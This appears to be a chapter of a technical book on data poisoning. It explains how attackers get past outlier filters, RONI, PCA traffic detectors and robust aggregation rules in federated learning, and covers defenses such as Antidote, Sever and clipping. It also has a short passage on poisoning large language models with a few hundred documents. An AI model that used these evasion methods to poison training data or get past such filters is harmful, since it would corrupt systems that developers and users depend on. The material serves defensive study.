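Many filters never measure a point's effect on accuracy. They remove outliers, the points that look unlike the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked five filters of this kind:

- The L2 filter removes points far from the centre of their class.
- The slab filter also measures distance from the class centre, but only along the line that joins the centres of the two classes.
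- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and removes the points that the model fits worst.
- The SVD filter finds a limited set of directions that accounts for most of the variation in the data, and removes points that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbor filter removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbor.

The attacker could add poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages for an Enron email training set of 4,137. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class, so it could have removed all the poison. The attack still raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on the Enron email and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, whichever of the five filters the defender used.

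Koh and colleagues got past the last three filters by putting the poison points close together. If six points lie in the same place, each has five neighbors at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbor filter doesn't flag them. A cluster also gets past the loss filter, because the model can reduce its error on all the points by fitting that one place. The SVD filter is likely to treat the cluster's direction as normal.

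Clustering the poison points does not help against the L2 and slab filters, because a small amount of poison can hardly move the centre of a class. But for the same reason, the attacker can calculate the filters' limits beforehand. One version of the attack moves each poison point slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and returns any point that leaves the permitted region to the nearest permitted position. It then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. The resulting poison does a great deal of damage without crossing the limits.

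Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker on common linear classifiers with two classes loses no power by having to cluster the poison points, if the permitted regions are convex. A region is convex if it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points. In that case, two distinct poison points, one for each class, can do whatever a larger variety could if the attacker repeats them often enough. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

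Email posed a further problem because word counts must be whole numbers, and rounding fractional counts can push a point outside the L2 limit. Koh and colleagues therefore kept the expected distance after rounding within the limit. They also adapted an earlier kind of attack to stay inside the limits, but without the rounding adjustment and their other improvements, it never raised the error on email above 10%.

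The damage also depended on the data. The version of the attack that adjusts points step by step raised the error from 1% to 8% on pictures of dogs and fish but hardly changed it on handwritten ones and sevens, which are easy to separate. Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues had shown mathematically that the L2 and slab filters together protect the digit data against small amounts of poison.

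Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Their figures therefore show what a well-informed attacker can do. An attacker who has to guess the defender's data would probably do less damage.

### RONI when contributors have different data

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model together. Each device calculates a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change, called an update, to a server, which combines the updates. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, adapted RONI to this setting by having the server measure how each update affects accuracy on a validation set.

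Researchers trained a model to recognize handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held images of only one digit. Five attackers sent updates trained on images of ones labeled as sevens. The validation set had 10,000 images, spread evenly over the digits. After 3,000 rounds, all five attackers had negative scores, which meant rejection, but so did nine of the ten honest clients. Only the client with correctly labeled images of ones had a positive score.

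An honest client that has only threes sends an update that biases the model toward answering "three", which lowers accuracy on the other nine digits. RONI can't distinguish this update from an attack. The client with the ones probably avoided rejection because its updates undid the attackers' damage. A server that rejected every update RONI flagged would have learned from that client alone.

The same data show that overall accuracy can hide a targeted attack. In another experiment, which had no defense, two attackers made the model label 96% of ones as sevens, while its accuracy on the other digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

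Fung and colleagues proposed comparing the updates with one another instead. Their defense, FoolsGold, reduces the influence of clients whose updates keep pointing in similar directions, on the assumption that attackers with a common aim send more similar updates than honest clients do. With five attackers, it held the attack's success rate to 2% or less for every pair of digits they tried. But it depends on honest clients having different data and on there being more than one attacker. In one test with a lone attacker, it penalized honest clients so much that overall accuracy fell below 80%.

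### Three causes of failure

A filter that judges each training point separately can miss poison even if it tests exactly the right input. tRONI measured each point's effect on the attacker's own target, and it still repaired only 15% of the malware attacks. Most of the poison apps had too little effect individually to stand out, although an average of 77 together were enough for an attack to succeed. A larger or better test set cannot solve this problem, because the defender has to test groups of points, and there are far too many possible groups to test.

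RONI also fails when its quiz set has poor coverage. On malware, testing on the attack's target instead of the general quiz set raised the share of attacks repaired from zero to 15%. On exploit prediction the share rose to 40%, but the classifier lost a third of its performance. In federated learning, the quiz set covered every digit and matched the overall population, but it did not match any single client, so RONI rejected honest contributions. A defender could give each client a quiz set that suits its data, but the server has no access to that data, and an attacker could claim whatever data suited the poison.

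The attacker's knowledge of the rule matters most in the experiments by Koh and colleagues. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but their own attacks did, with no more poison, because they were designed to keep the poisoned points within the filters' limits. StingRay's third step uses the same approach against RONI by discarding poison that is too harmful on its own. In practice the attacker does not need to know the exact threshold, since he can leave a margin and add more points.

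### What filters still catch

Defenders of these filters can reply that most bad data does not come from a careful opponent. Someone may mislabel a file, a sensor may fail, or a spammer may copy an old attack. Removing this data is worthwhile even if a careful opponent could get past the filter.

There is evidence that filters help against crude attacks. RONI rejected every dictionary-attack message in the 2010 tests. Koh and colleagues found that the L2 filter was essential, because without it a poison point can lie arbitrarily far away and change the model without limit. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few more percentage points. An attacker who has to stay within these limits needs more skill and more knowledge of the data.

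None of the four groups tested filters on accidental errors alone. Koh and colleagues do say that outlier filters are typically good at finding bad points that arise independently, such as errors from noise. If a hundred careless people each mislabel one file, their errors will not be coordinated to stay just inside a filter's limit. But if one faulty program mislabels a hundred similar files, they may form a cluster and pass the filter for the same reason the poison did.

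The case for filtering is weaker when the filter harms legitimate data. The micromodels discarded the entire training set for the Android detector, and RONI rejected 90% of the honest clients in the federated test. Defenders need to measure this harm on their own data, including rare but legitimate cases, because a filter that does little harm on one inbox may do severe harm on data from many different sources.

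### Cheaper measures of a point's effect

RONI's basic idea, that a training point's value is its effect on accuracy, also underlies data valuation, which assigns a value to each item in a training set. One method uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It averages the change in performance from adding a point to training sets of every possible size, whereas RONI uses only one size. The exact calculation needs far more training runs than RONI does, so in practice people approximate it.

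An influence estimate avoids retraining for each point. The defender trains one model on all n points and calculates three things: g, the direction in which a small change to the model would most increase its error on the quiz set; H, a matrix that describes how sharply the training error curves around the finished model; and v, the same kind of direction as g but for the error on the single training point. Removing the point changes the error on the quiz set by approximately

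(1/n) · gᵀH⁻¹v

If the result is negative, the model would do better without the point. The slow part to calculate, gᵀH⁻¹, is the same for every point, so the defender calculates it once and then does only a short multiplication for each point.

Attackers can use the same mathematics. Koh and colleagues used gᵀH⁻¹ to calculate how moving a poison point would change the classifier's error, and so where to move it. Even with shortcuts for the calculation, they found this version of their attack too slow for the film reviews, which had 89,527 features. The approximation is also least reliable where a small change in the data changes the model a lot.

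Like RONI, influence estimates depend on the quiz set. They handle groups more flexibly, because the defender can add up the estimates for all the points from one source and check whether the total is suspicious. The sum still ignores interactions between points, such as when SpamBayes stops using a word only after several attack messages.

### A few documents among millions

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a successful attack took nearly the same number of poisoned documents in large language models of different sizes. Larger models usually train on more text, much of it from the web, so the poison an attacker needs makes up a smaller share of their training data. Defenders had often assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger collections safer.

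When so few documents are poisoned, a point-by-point test would discard far more good documents than bad ones. RONI rejected about 3% of ordinary messages in the 2010 experiment. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a collection of 10 million documents contains 300 poisoned ones. A filter with the same error rate would discard about 300,000 good documents to find at most 300 bad ones. With 100 million documents and the same 300 poisoned ones, it would discard about 3 million. Training a separate model to test each document is also infeasible, and a document that affects the model's answers only in rare circumstances will barely change the model's score on a general quiz.

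Checking where data came from can reduce the problem, because the defender then judges sources instead of single documents. In 2017, Baracaldo and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into segments by origin and removing those that are probably malicious. Fung and colleagues object that this requires assumptions about data collection that are unrealistic when many clients supply data from many sources. Web text raises a similar difficulty. Recording each page's address and date helps the defender remove everything from a site that turns out to be bad, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents can spread them over many sites.

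## Estimators and thresholds that a few bad points cannot move

A defender who can't identify the bad training points can keep all the data and limit how much any part of it affects the model. Statisticians worked on this problem long before attackers poisoned spam filters, because ordinary data also contains faulty readings and typing errors. In robust statistics, they assume that most of the data follows a known pattern and that the rest could be anything, including the worst values an opponent could choose.

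### Breakdown point and influence

If nine of ten measurements are 10 and the tenth is 1,000, the mean is 109 and the median is 10. If the tenth is 1,000,000, the mean rises to 100,009 and the median stays at 10.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that lets an attacker move it as far as he likes. One bad value can do this to the mean, however many good values there are, so its breakdown point is zero. For the median, half the values must be bad. For a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% of the values and averages the rest, more than 10% must be bad.

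The influence function measures smaller effects. It gives the change in an estimate, per unit of contamination, when a tiny share of the data sits at some value x. For the mean, it is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x grows. The median has a bounded influence function because a value far above the middle counts no more than one slightly above it. An attacker can still shift the median somewhat. Adding two values of 1,000 to the whole numbers from 1 to 9 moves it from 5 to 6.

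In their 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues recommended procedures with a high breakdown point and a bounded influence function. The median has both, but when the data are normally distributed and nobody is attacking, it needs about 57% more data than the mean to reach the same precision.

### What a complexity penalty does

Regularization, the only defense that the 2006 paper listed against every kind of training-time attack, works differently. Take the ten measurements again, and suppose the defender expects a value near 10 before seeing any data. The penalized estimate is the m that minimizes

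Σ(xᵢ − m)² + λ(m − 10)²

With λ = 10, the estimate is 59.5 instead of 109, so the penalty has halved the outlier's effect. But if the attacker sends a million instead of 1,000, the estimate rises to about 50,000. The breakdown point is still zero, because the penalty reduces the bad value's influence but doesn't limit it.

The loss, which measures how badly the model fits each point, has to limit how hard a point can pull on the estimate. With a squared loss, a point pulls harder the further it is from the estimate m. With an absolute loss, |xᵢ − m|, every point pulls equally hard, and the total loss is smallest when m is the median. Barreno and colleagues cite 2004 work by Christmann and Steinwart, which found that certain common losses have a bounded influence function when the learner also uses a suitable penalty.

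Penalties alone have often failed to stop poisoning. SpamBayes's word scores include such a penalty, but the dictionary attack still ruined the filter. Jagielski and colleagues successfully poisoned ridge regression, which is ordinary regression with a penalty on large coefficients. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) extended poisoning from simple anomaly detectors to support vector machines, whose training includes a complexity penalty. An attacker can offset the penalty by sending more points or more extreme ones.

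### The share of bad data that no learner can tolerate

Some poisoning would succeed against any learner. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li that a learner can, in general, keep its error rate at ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1 + ε) of the training points. For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 4.76%.

An example shows why the limit holds. Suppose two rules for sorting mail agree on 95% of messages and give opposite answers on the other 5%. A clean training set of 10,000 messages contains about 500 of these disputed messages. The attacker adds 500 copies of them with the opposite labels, which make up 4.76% of the new total of 10,500. Every disputed message now appears equally often with each label, so no learner can tell which rule is right, and one that picks the wrong rule misjudges 5% of all mail.

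This is the worst case over all possible data, so the error on real data may be lower. In the attack by Koh and colleagues on Enron email, 3% of poison raised the error rate of a linear classifier to 24%. By this argument, the same amount could force an error rate of only about 3% on an ideal learner, so most of the damage probably came from the way the classifier learned and was avoidable in principle.

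### What it costs to drag a detector that never forgets

In 2006 Barreno and colleagues calculated how many points an attacker needs to move a centroid detector's center to a chosen position, assuming the detector keeps every point it accepts.

Suppose it starts with N points. The attacker's first point, on the edge of the ball, moves the mean by 1/(N + 1) of a radius towards his goal. The next point moves the mean by 1/(N + 2), then 1/(N + 3), and so on, because each new point is averaged with a larger pile. After A attack points the total shift is

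1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + A)

which is at most ln((N + A)/N). To move the centre by D radii, the attacker therefore needs at least

A ≥ N(eᴰ − 1)

| Distance D, in radii | Attack points needed when N = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 105 |
| 1 | about 1,718 |
| 2 | about 6,389 |

The number of points an attacker needs grows exponentially with D, the distance to the goal measured in radii. Halving the radius puts a goal that was one radius away at two radii and raises the number needed from 1,718 to 6,389. A smaller radius therefore makes the attack harder, but it also causes more false alarms on ordinary traffic.

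The attacker does best when the detector retrains after every point. Points sent in one batch all lie on the edge of the old ball, so they can't move the centre by even one full radius, however many there are. If the detector retrains only ten times during the attack, then by the same reasoning the attacker needs about 8,300 points to move the centre two radii.

The model assumes a strong attacker, who knows the algorithm, the features and the current centre. It also assumes that no ordinary traffic arrives during the attack, which would make his task harder. The important assumption, though, favors the defender, because the detector never discards old data. With constant weights, as in the earlier example, about 2,000 points are enough to move the centre two radii, because the total weight of the past data does not grow. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*,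 acknowledge a drawback of the exponential bound, which is that a model that keeps all its past data adapts less and less to normal changes.

Kloft and Laskov studied the more realistic detector, which forgets, and gave the attacker only part of the traffic. Suppose he sends a share v of the points. Each of his points pushes the centre one radius' worth towards the goal, and each ordinary point pulls it back in proportion to how far it has already moved. The two forces balance, on average, when

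D = v/(1 − v)

An attacker who sends 5% of the traffic can move the centre only about 0.05 radii, however long he continues. To move it two radii, he would have to send two thirds of the traffic.

This assumes that the detector accepts all ordinary traffic. As the centre moves, the detector starts rejecting ordinary points on the far side, which then stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also considered having the operator stop retraining when the false alarm rate exceeds a cap. With a 1% cap and an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.063 radii. They concluded that the attack is easy against an unprotected detector, but that such constraints can make it as hard as the defender likes. To apply the cap, the defender has to know the false alarm rate, so somebody must check a sample of alarms.

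### Poisoning a detector on a backbone network

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) moved from model detectors to one that Lakhina and colleagues had proposed for real backbone networks. It was meant to catch sudden surges of traffic, such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with more traffic than it can handle. Such floods are hard to see among all the other traffic on a backbone link.

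The detector relies on principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. It works as follows:

1. Measure the traffic volume on every link at regular intervals and subtract each link's average.
2. Find the few directions that account for most of the variation. On Abilene, an American research network with 54 measured links, four were enough.
3. Split each new measurement into the part that lies along these directions, which counts as normal, and a residual.
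4. Raise an alarm if the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold.

The second step is vulnerable because PCA treats any direction with a lot of variation as normal. An attacker who plans to flood a victim along a certain route can send extra traffic, or "chaff", along it throughout the training week. The volume of chaff has to vary, because a constant amount would change only the average, which the detector subtracts.

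For example, suppose traffic on a network's two links rises and falls together, with a standard deviation of 10 on each. The main direction then points equally along both links, and a flood of 20 units on link A alone leaves a residual of 14.1. During training, the attacker adds chaff to link A with a standard deviation of 17.3. This turns the main direction towards link A, from 45 degrees away to about 17, and the same flood leaves a residual of only 5.8. The residuals of the training data now have a standard deviation of 8.3, so the flood doesn't stand out.

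Rubinstein and colleagues gave their attackers three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker adds a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker can see the traffic on the link where he injects chaff. He adds chaff only when that traffic is above a set level, typically its average, and adds more the further above it is, which stretches the peaks and increases the variance efficiently. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can inject chaff anywhere. Rubinstein and colleagues admitted that this last attacker is unrealistic and included him to find out how bad the damage could get.

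Without poisoning, 3.67% of floods evaded the detector. Huang and colleagues report that 28% did when a locally informed attacker added enough chaff to raise average link traffic by 10%. With moderate amounts of chaff, the detector's tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms approached that of random guessing.

An attacker who spreads the poisoning over many weeks needs less chaff in each one. The detector retrains weekly, after discarding any measurements it has flagged as anomalous. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker starts with very little chaff and increases it by a fixed percentage every week. Each week's detector accepts most of the chaff because the previous week's chaff has already shifted what counts as normal. Weekly increases of 5% or 15% raised the evasion rate substantially within a few weeks, while increases of 1% or 2% took many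 weeks but were harder to notice. Attackers can shift a centroid detector in the same way, and discarding flagged data fails to stop them for the same reason.

### Antidote's components and threshold

Rubinstein and colleagues kept the structure of the detector and replaced the two parts that outliers can distort.

PCA looks for directions with high variance, and variance squares every distance from the mean, so a few large values dominate it. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the values from their own median. For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4. If the 12 becomes 1,000, the MAD is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to 396. Antidote takes its components from an existing algorithm, PCA-GRID, which finds the directions with the largest MAD without trying every direction. In the attack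 above, chaff that appears in a minority of intervals greatly increases the variance on link A but adds little to the MAD.

Rubinstein and colleagues also changed the threshold. The original detector assumed that its residuals follow a normal distribution, in which large values are very rare. They saw that real residuals have longer tails and switched to a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink more slowly. For a target of one false alarm per 1,000 measurements, a Laplace cutoff lies about 42% further from the centre than a normal cutoff with the same standard deviation.

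Rubinstein and colleagues report that on Abilene data without poisoning, Antidote missed attacks and raised false alarms at nearly the same rates as the original PCA detector. Under poisoning, it let fewer floods through, discarded more of the contaminated training data and protected nearly all the routes through the network. Its advantage over PCA, which they call "enormous", grew with the amount of chaff.

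Their evidence has two limits. First, all three attackers tried to increase variance, which PCA maximizes and Antidote ignores. An attacker who knew about Antidote would try to increase the MAD instead. Second, the MAD's breakdown point of 50% covers an attacker who controls a minority of the measurements and can set them to any value. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker on a network can't fully control any measurement, because each includes other people's traffic, but he can add a little traffic to every one. If he does that in most intervals, the MAD will move, and its breakdown point doesn't limit how far.

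The defense may also help when nobody is attacking. Ringberg and colleagues had earlier found that routing outages could distort the normal directions that PCA learns. Rubinstein and colleagues suggested that their robust version might reduce this sensitivity, but left the question to future work.

### Spam thresholds that follow the data

Antidote's threshold depends on its training data. Nelson and colleagues had tried a similar approach on SpamBayes in 2008, a year before Antidote. Attack messages full of ordinary words raise the scores of both spam and ham. If all the scores rose together, the messages would keep their order, and a filter could still separate spam from ham by raising its cutoffs.

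Their filter sets the cutoffs itself, in place of the fixed 0.15 and 0.9. It trains on half of the training mail and scores the other half. For any possible cutoff t, it counts the messages on the wrong side, meaning spam scoring below t and ham scoring above it, and calculates

g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

When t is low, almost no spam scores below it and g is near 0, and g rises toward 1 as t increases. The filter sets its lower cutoff where g is 0.05 and its upper cutoff where g is 0.95. Mail below the lower cutoff counts as ham, and mail above the upper cutoff counts as spam. For example, if 10 spam messages score below some t and 190 ham messages score above it, g is 0.05 and t becomes the lower cutoff. Nelson and colleagues also tried g values of 0.10 and 0.90, which leave a narrower band of unsure messages.

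The tests of both versions used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, with dictionary-attack messages making up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set. The filter never labeled ham as spam, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham unsure. But even when attack messages were only 1% of the training set, it labeled almost all spam unsure too. Users would get their real mail but would also have to look through nearly all the spam.

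The cause is probably that scores can't go above 1. Most spam already scores close to 1, so the attack can raise its scores only a little, while ham scores can rise much further. The two groups end up close together near 1, and no cutoff separates them well. Moving a threshold can correct a shift in the scores, but it can't restore information lost from the word scores. RONI, tested in the same paper, avoided the problem by keeping the attack messages out of training.

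*Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, from the security company F-Secure, describes a further weakness of thresholds set from data. In its example, several customers together train a detector that learns how often one program launches another and flags the rarest launches. A malicious participant adds many records of rare launches unrelated to the planned attack. These fill the low end of the score distribution and lower every alarm threshold, so a launch has to be even rarer to be flagged.

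A median withstands bad data up to half of the total, but a threshold set at the lowest 1% of scores withstands only about 1%. If a detector has 10,000 honest records, just over 100 fake ones with lower scores fill the bottom 1%, and the threshold falls below every honest score. Operators nearly always set alarm thresholds at an extreme percentile because they want few false alarms, so these thresholds are among the easiest statistics to poison.

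### Why medians weaken when there are many features

The median gives much weaker protection when each data point has thousands of features. Taking the median of each feature separately is easy, but an attacker can shift each median slightly, and these small shifts can add up to a large one.

Suppose the data has 10,000 features, each with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Five percent of the points are bad, and the attacker sets every feature of every bad point to 1. No single value looks odd, since it is only one standard deviation from the mean. The bad points are √10,000 = 100 from the centre, as far as a typical honest point, so a filter based on that distance doesn't catch them either. Each feature's median moves by about 0.066, which puts the estimate 6.6 from the true mean over all 10,000 features. The plain mean would move by only 5. With a million features, the median's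 error would be 66. For a fixed share of bad data, the error grows with the square root of the number of features.

Statisticians knew of estimators that avoid this growth, but the time needed to calculate them increased exponentially with the number of features. In 2016 the computer scientist Ilias Diakonikolas and five colleagues published practical algorithms. One of them searches for the direction in which the data varies most. In the example, honest data has a variance of 1 in every direction, but the variance along the line towards the bad points is about 476. The algorithm removes the points furthest out along that direction and repeats the search until no direction has more variance than honest data should.

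If the honest data follows a normal distribution with a known spread and a share ε of the data is bad, the estimate lies within a constant times ε√log(1/ε) of the true mean. If the defender knows only that the honest data has bounded variance, the error is at most a constant times √ε. Neither bound grows with the number of features, so adding features no longer lets the attacker cause a larger error, though it still requires more data.

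PCA-based detectors treat high variance as a sign of normal traffic, which is why chaff fools them. The SVD filter that Koh and colleagues defeated has the same flaw. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead treat unexpected variance as a sign of tampering, but they assume the defender knows how much variance honest data has, and someone defending a spam filter seldom does.

In 2018, members of the group extended the method to training classifiers and regression models, in a system called Sever. It trains a model, computes the direction in which each training point pulls the model, and removes the points whose pulls are unusually strong in a shared direction. On spam data with 1% of the training points corrupted, Sever had an error rate of 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for simpler defenses and 3% for training on clean data.

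### Averaging updates from strangers

Robust averaging has a new use in federated learning. In the basic method, the server takes the mean of the clients' updates. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, so one malicious client can move the shared model anywhere by sending a large enough update.

From 2017 on, researchers proposed replacements for the mean, and three became the standard points of comparison. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each number in the update separately. Krum, by Blanchard and colleagues, selects one client's whole update. If there are n clients and at most f are malicious, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbors and selects the update with the smallest sum.

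Suppose five clients send the numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9, and the server allows for one attacker. The mean is 2.74. The median is 1.2, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is 1.23. Krum adds up the squared distances from each number to its two nearest neighbors and picks the number with the smallest sum. That is 1.1, with a sum of 0.02, while the sum for 9 is over 118.

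Attackers soon exploited the gap that the 10,000-feature example shows. In 2019 Baruch and colleagues had all the malicious clients shift every number in their updates by the same small amount. The rules let the shift through because it was well within the spread of the honest updates. The shift recurred in every round, and its effects built up. With control of 20% of the clients, Baruch and colleagues cut the accuracy of an image classifier by 50%. In 2020 Fang and colleagues designed attacks on particular rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, and substantially raised the error rates of models trained with those rules.

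The rules also discard useful contributions. If only one client in ten has images of threes, as in the digit experiment by Fung and colleagues, a median over all clients will largely remove that client's contribution. Krum, which selects a single client's update, would in each round use an update trained on only one digit. Larger differences among honest clients also make an attacker's update harder to detect.

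Some researchers doubt that a service with many users needs these rules. In 2022 Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that published attacks assumed an unrealistically large share of malicious clients, often 20% or more. In a service with millions of phones, an attacker would struggle to control even 0.1%. They found that indiscriminate poisoning did little damage at such shares, even with simple defenses such as limiting the size of each update. Their argument doesn't apply to small groups, such as ten hospitals, where one dishonest member makes up 10%. Targeted attacks also need fewer malicious clients than indiscriminate ones.

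### Use in 2025 and 2026

Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum as ready-made options for robust averaging. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, NIST still lists such rules among the defenses against poisoned updates, but warns that a motivated attacker can get past them by accounting for the rule when designing the attack.

Clipping is the simplest version and the most widely used outside research, though companies adopted it mainly to protect privacy. Google trains the word-prediction models in Gboard, its phone keyboard, by federated learning with clipped updates. The system scales down any update that exceeds a fixed length, then adds random noise. If the server averages 1,000 clipped updates, no phone can move the average by more than a thousandth of the clipping length. This is bounded influence in the sense of robust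 statistics. Clipping also works when encryption limits the server to the sum of the updates, whereas medians and Krum require the individual updates. But if the phones do the clipping themselves, an attacker's phone can skip it unless the server can check.

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, trained from scratch with clipping and noise. This training guarantees that adding or removing one training sequence of about a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e², about 7.4, apart from a tiny failure probability. It also substantially reduced the model's performance on clean data, which Google compared to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

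The same guarantee gives some protection against poisoning, but the factor compounds with every poisoned sequence. For 250 sequences it is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. The attacks on language models reported in October 2025 needed only a few hundred documents. Robust estimators don't help much either, because they limit how far bad data can move a model's average behavior, and an attacker who wants the model to misbehave only on a rare phrase doesn't need to change the average.

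## Choosing and weighting features with the attacker in mind

Cleaning the training set does nothing against test-time attacks such as misspelled words and harmless padding, which change the features the filter measures. A designer who expects such attacks can look for features that are hard to change and keep the classifier from relying too heavily on a few features.

### Features that survive misspelling

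SpamBayes treats "Viagra", "Vi@gra" and "V|agra" as three unrelated words. Graham had argued in 2002 that a filter would learn the common misspellings from new mail. Sculley, Wachman and Brodley pointed out in *Spam Filtering using Inexact String Matching in Explicit Feature Space* (2006) that there are too many misspellings, and that each may appear only rarely. They found hundreds of variants of "Viagra" in the TREC 2005 spam corpus. Spammers can also run two words together, which gives a filter with a vocabulary of 50,000 words up to 2.5 billion more "words" to learn.

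Their filter records which short sequences of characters occur anywhere in a message, rather than which words. Biologists use the same method to compare genes that have mutated. "Viagra" contains four sequences of three characters: via, iag, agr and gra. "Viaggra" contains three of these four, so the filter still recognizes most of it. "Vi@gra" shares only gra. To catch such cases, the filter also records every sequence with its second character removed. Both "iag" and "i@g" then become "ig", which gives the two spellings another sequence in common. The filter records only whether a sequence is present, so a spammer gains nothing by repeating a harmless phrase.

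Sculley and colleagues entered the filter in the 2006 TREC spam competition, which measured the chance that a random spam message gets a lower score than a random legitimate one. On the 2005 mail this chance was about 0.02%, compared with 0.4% for the median filter in the 2005 competition. On the public English mail of 2006 it was 0.04% to 0.06%, against a median of 0.3%. On one of the two private collections the filter did slightly worse than the median. Spammers had written their messages to get past older filters, so the test did not measure how well this filter would work once they adapted to it. For example, the filter did better on the English mail when it read only the first 3,000 characters of each message, but a spammer who knew this could start with 3,000 harmless characters.

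The gaps may not have been necessary, since a year later the same group reported in *Relaxed Online SVMs* that plain four-character sequences consistently worked best on spam.

### Features that work by accident

A feature can also look useful because of a quirk in the data. In 1999 MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated a network for DARPA, the US defense research agency, so that researchers could compare intrusion detectors. *An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server and found regularities that came from the simulation. Certain values of the time-to-live field, which limits how many routers may pass a packet on, appeared only in attacks. A detector could use these values to catch those attacks with very few false alarms, without having learned anything about intrusion.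 When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the simulation, the five anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

An attacker can set the time-to-live field to almost any value without giving anything up. So when a feature separates the classes very well, the designer should find out why, and what an attacker would have to give up to change it. High accuracy on the data set shows neither. Researchers were slow to take the warning. Six years later, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, noted that the data had been widely used despite its known flaws. They also found that its background traffic contained no damaged or unusual packets, which real networks carry all the time.

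### Training for the loss of the best words

Even informative features become a weakness if the classifier depends on one or two of them. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained a classifier on the assumption that an opponent will delete the K most useful features from every input. They started from the support vector machine, a common classifier that gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features present. It labels a message spam if the total is positive and ham if it is negative.

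Write x for the features of a training message, w for the weights, and y for the label, which is +1 for spam and −1 for ham. Then y(w·x) is the margin, which is large when the classifier is right by a wide distance. Ordinary training charges a loss of 1 − y(w·x) for each message whose margin is below 1, and nothing for the others. Globerson and Roweis add a term s, the largest amount that any K features contribute to the margin of that message. They minimize

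½‖w‖² + C Σ [1 − y(w·x) + s]₊

where the sum runs over the training messages, the plus sign means that negative values count as zero, and C sets the balance between the loss and the penalty on large weights. Each message must now have a margin of at least 1 after it has lost its K best features.

Suppose the training set has three spam messages, "pills cheap", "pills online" and "pills order", and one legitimate message that contains none of these words. The classifier has a fixed offset, which the opponent can't delete. With a large C, the best weights are as follows.

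| | Ordinary training | Trained for the loss of one word (K = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 1.5 | 2 |
| cheap | 0.5 | 2 |
| online | 0.5 | 2 |
| order | 0.5 | 2 |
| Offset | −1 | −1 |

With ordinary training, "pills cheap" scores 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and counts as spam. If the spammer misspells "pills", the score falls to −0.5 and the message gets through. With the second set of weights, the message scores 3, and it still scores 1 if either word is removed. A weight of 2 on "pills" alone would separate the four messages, but the ordinary penalty on large weights spreads some weight to the other words. It doesn't spread enough to catch the message without "pills".

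In the same example, the other weights also misclassify mail that no attacker has altered. A customer's email that contains only "order" scores −0.5 with the ordinary weights, so the filter delivers it. With the other weights it scores 1, and the filter blocks it. If the training set had included such an email, no choice of weights could have given every message its margin, and the learner would have had to balance blocked legitimate mail against missed spam.

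For fixed weights, the worst K features to delete from a message are those with the K largest contributions. Globerson and Roweis used this fact to combine finding the worst deletion for every message and choosing the weights into a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve. The program needs a variable for every combination of message and feature, or about a million for 1,000 messages and 1,000 words, compared with about 2,000 in ordinary training. They also considered a less pessimistic case, in which the opponent must delete the same features from every message, but found no efficient way to solve it. Trying every set of 10 features out of 57 would mean checking 43 billion sets.

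They tested the method on two collections of email, one with 4,601 messages and 57 features and the other with 5,000 messages from one author's mailbox and 185 features. They trained on only 50 messages, deleted up to 50 features from each test message, and compared the results with an ordinary support vector machine. On the first collection, their method made fewer errors at every number of deletions, including zero. On the second, it did better up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than labeling every message legitimate. On handwritten digits, with 50 training images per digit and up to 150 of the 784 pixels deleted, its error also rose more slowly than the support vector machine's.

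Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier for the worst-case deletion of features but tested it only on random deletions. They also chose K using held-out data that had lost the same number of features as the test data, a number a defender wouldn't know in advance. The gain on unaltered mail probably came partly from the tiny training sets, which make an ordinary classifier likely to rely too heavily on a few words. Their method assumes that the attacker can only delete features, though spammers often find it easier to add harmless words.

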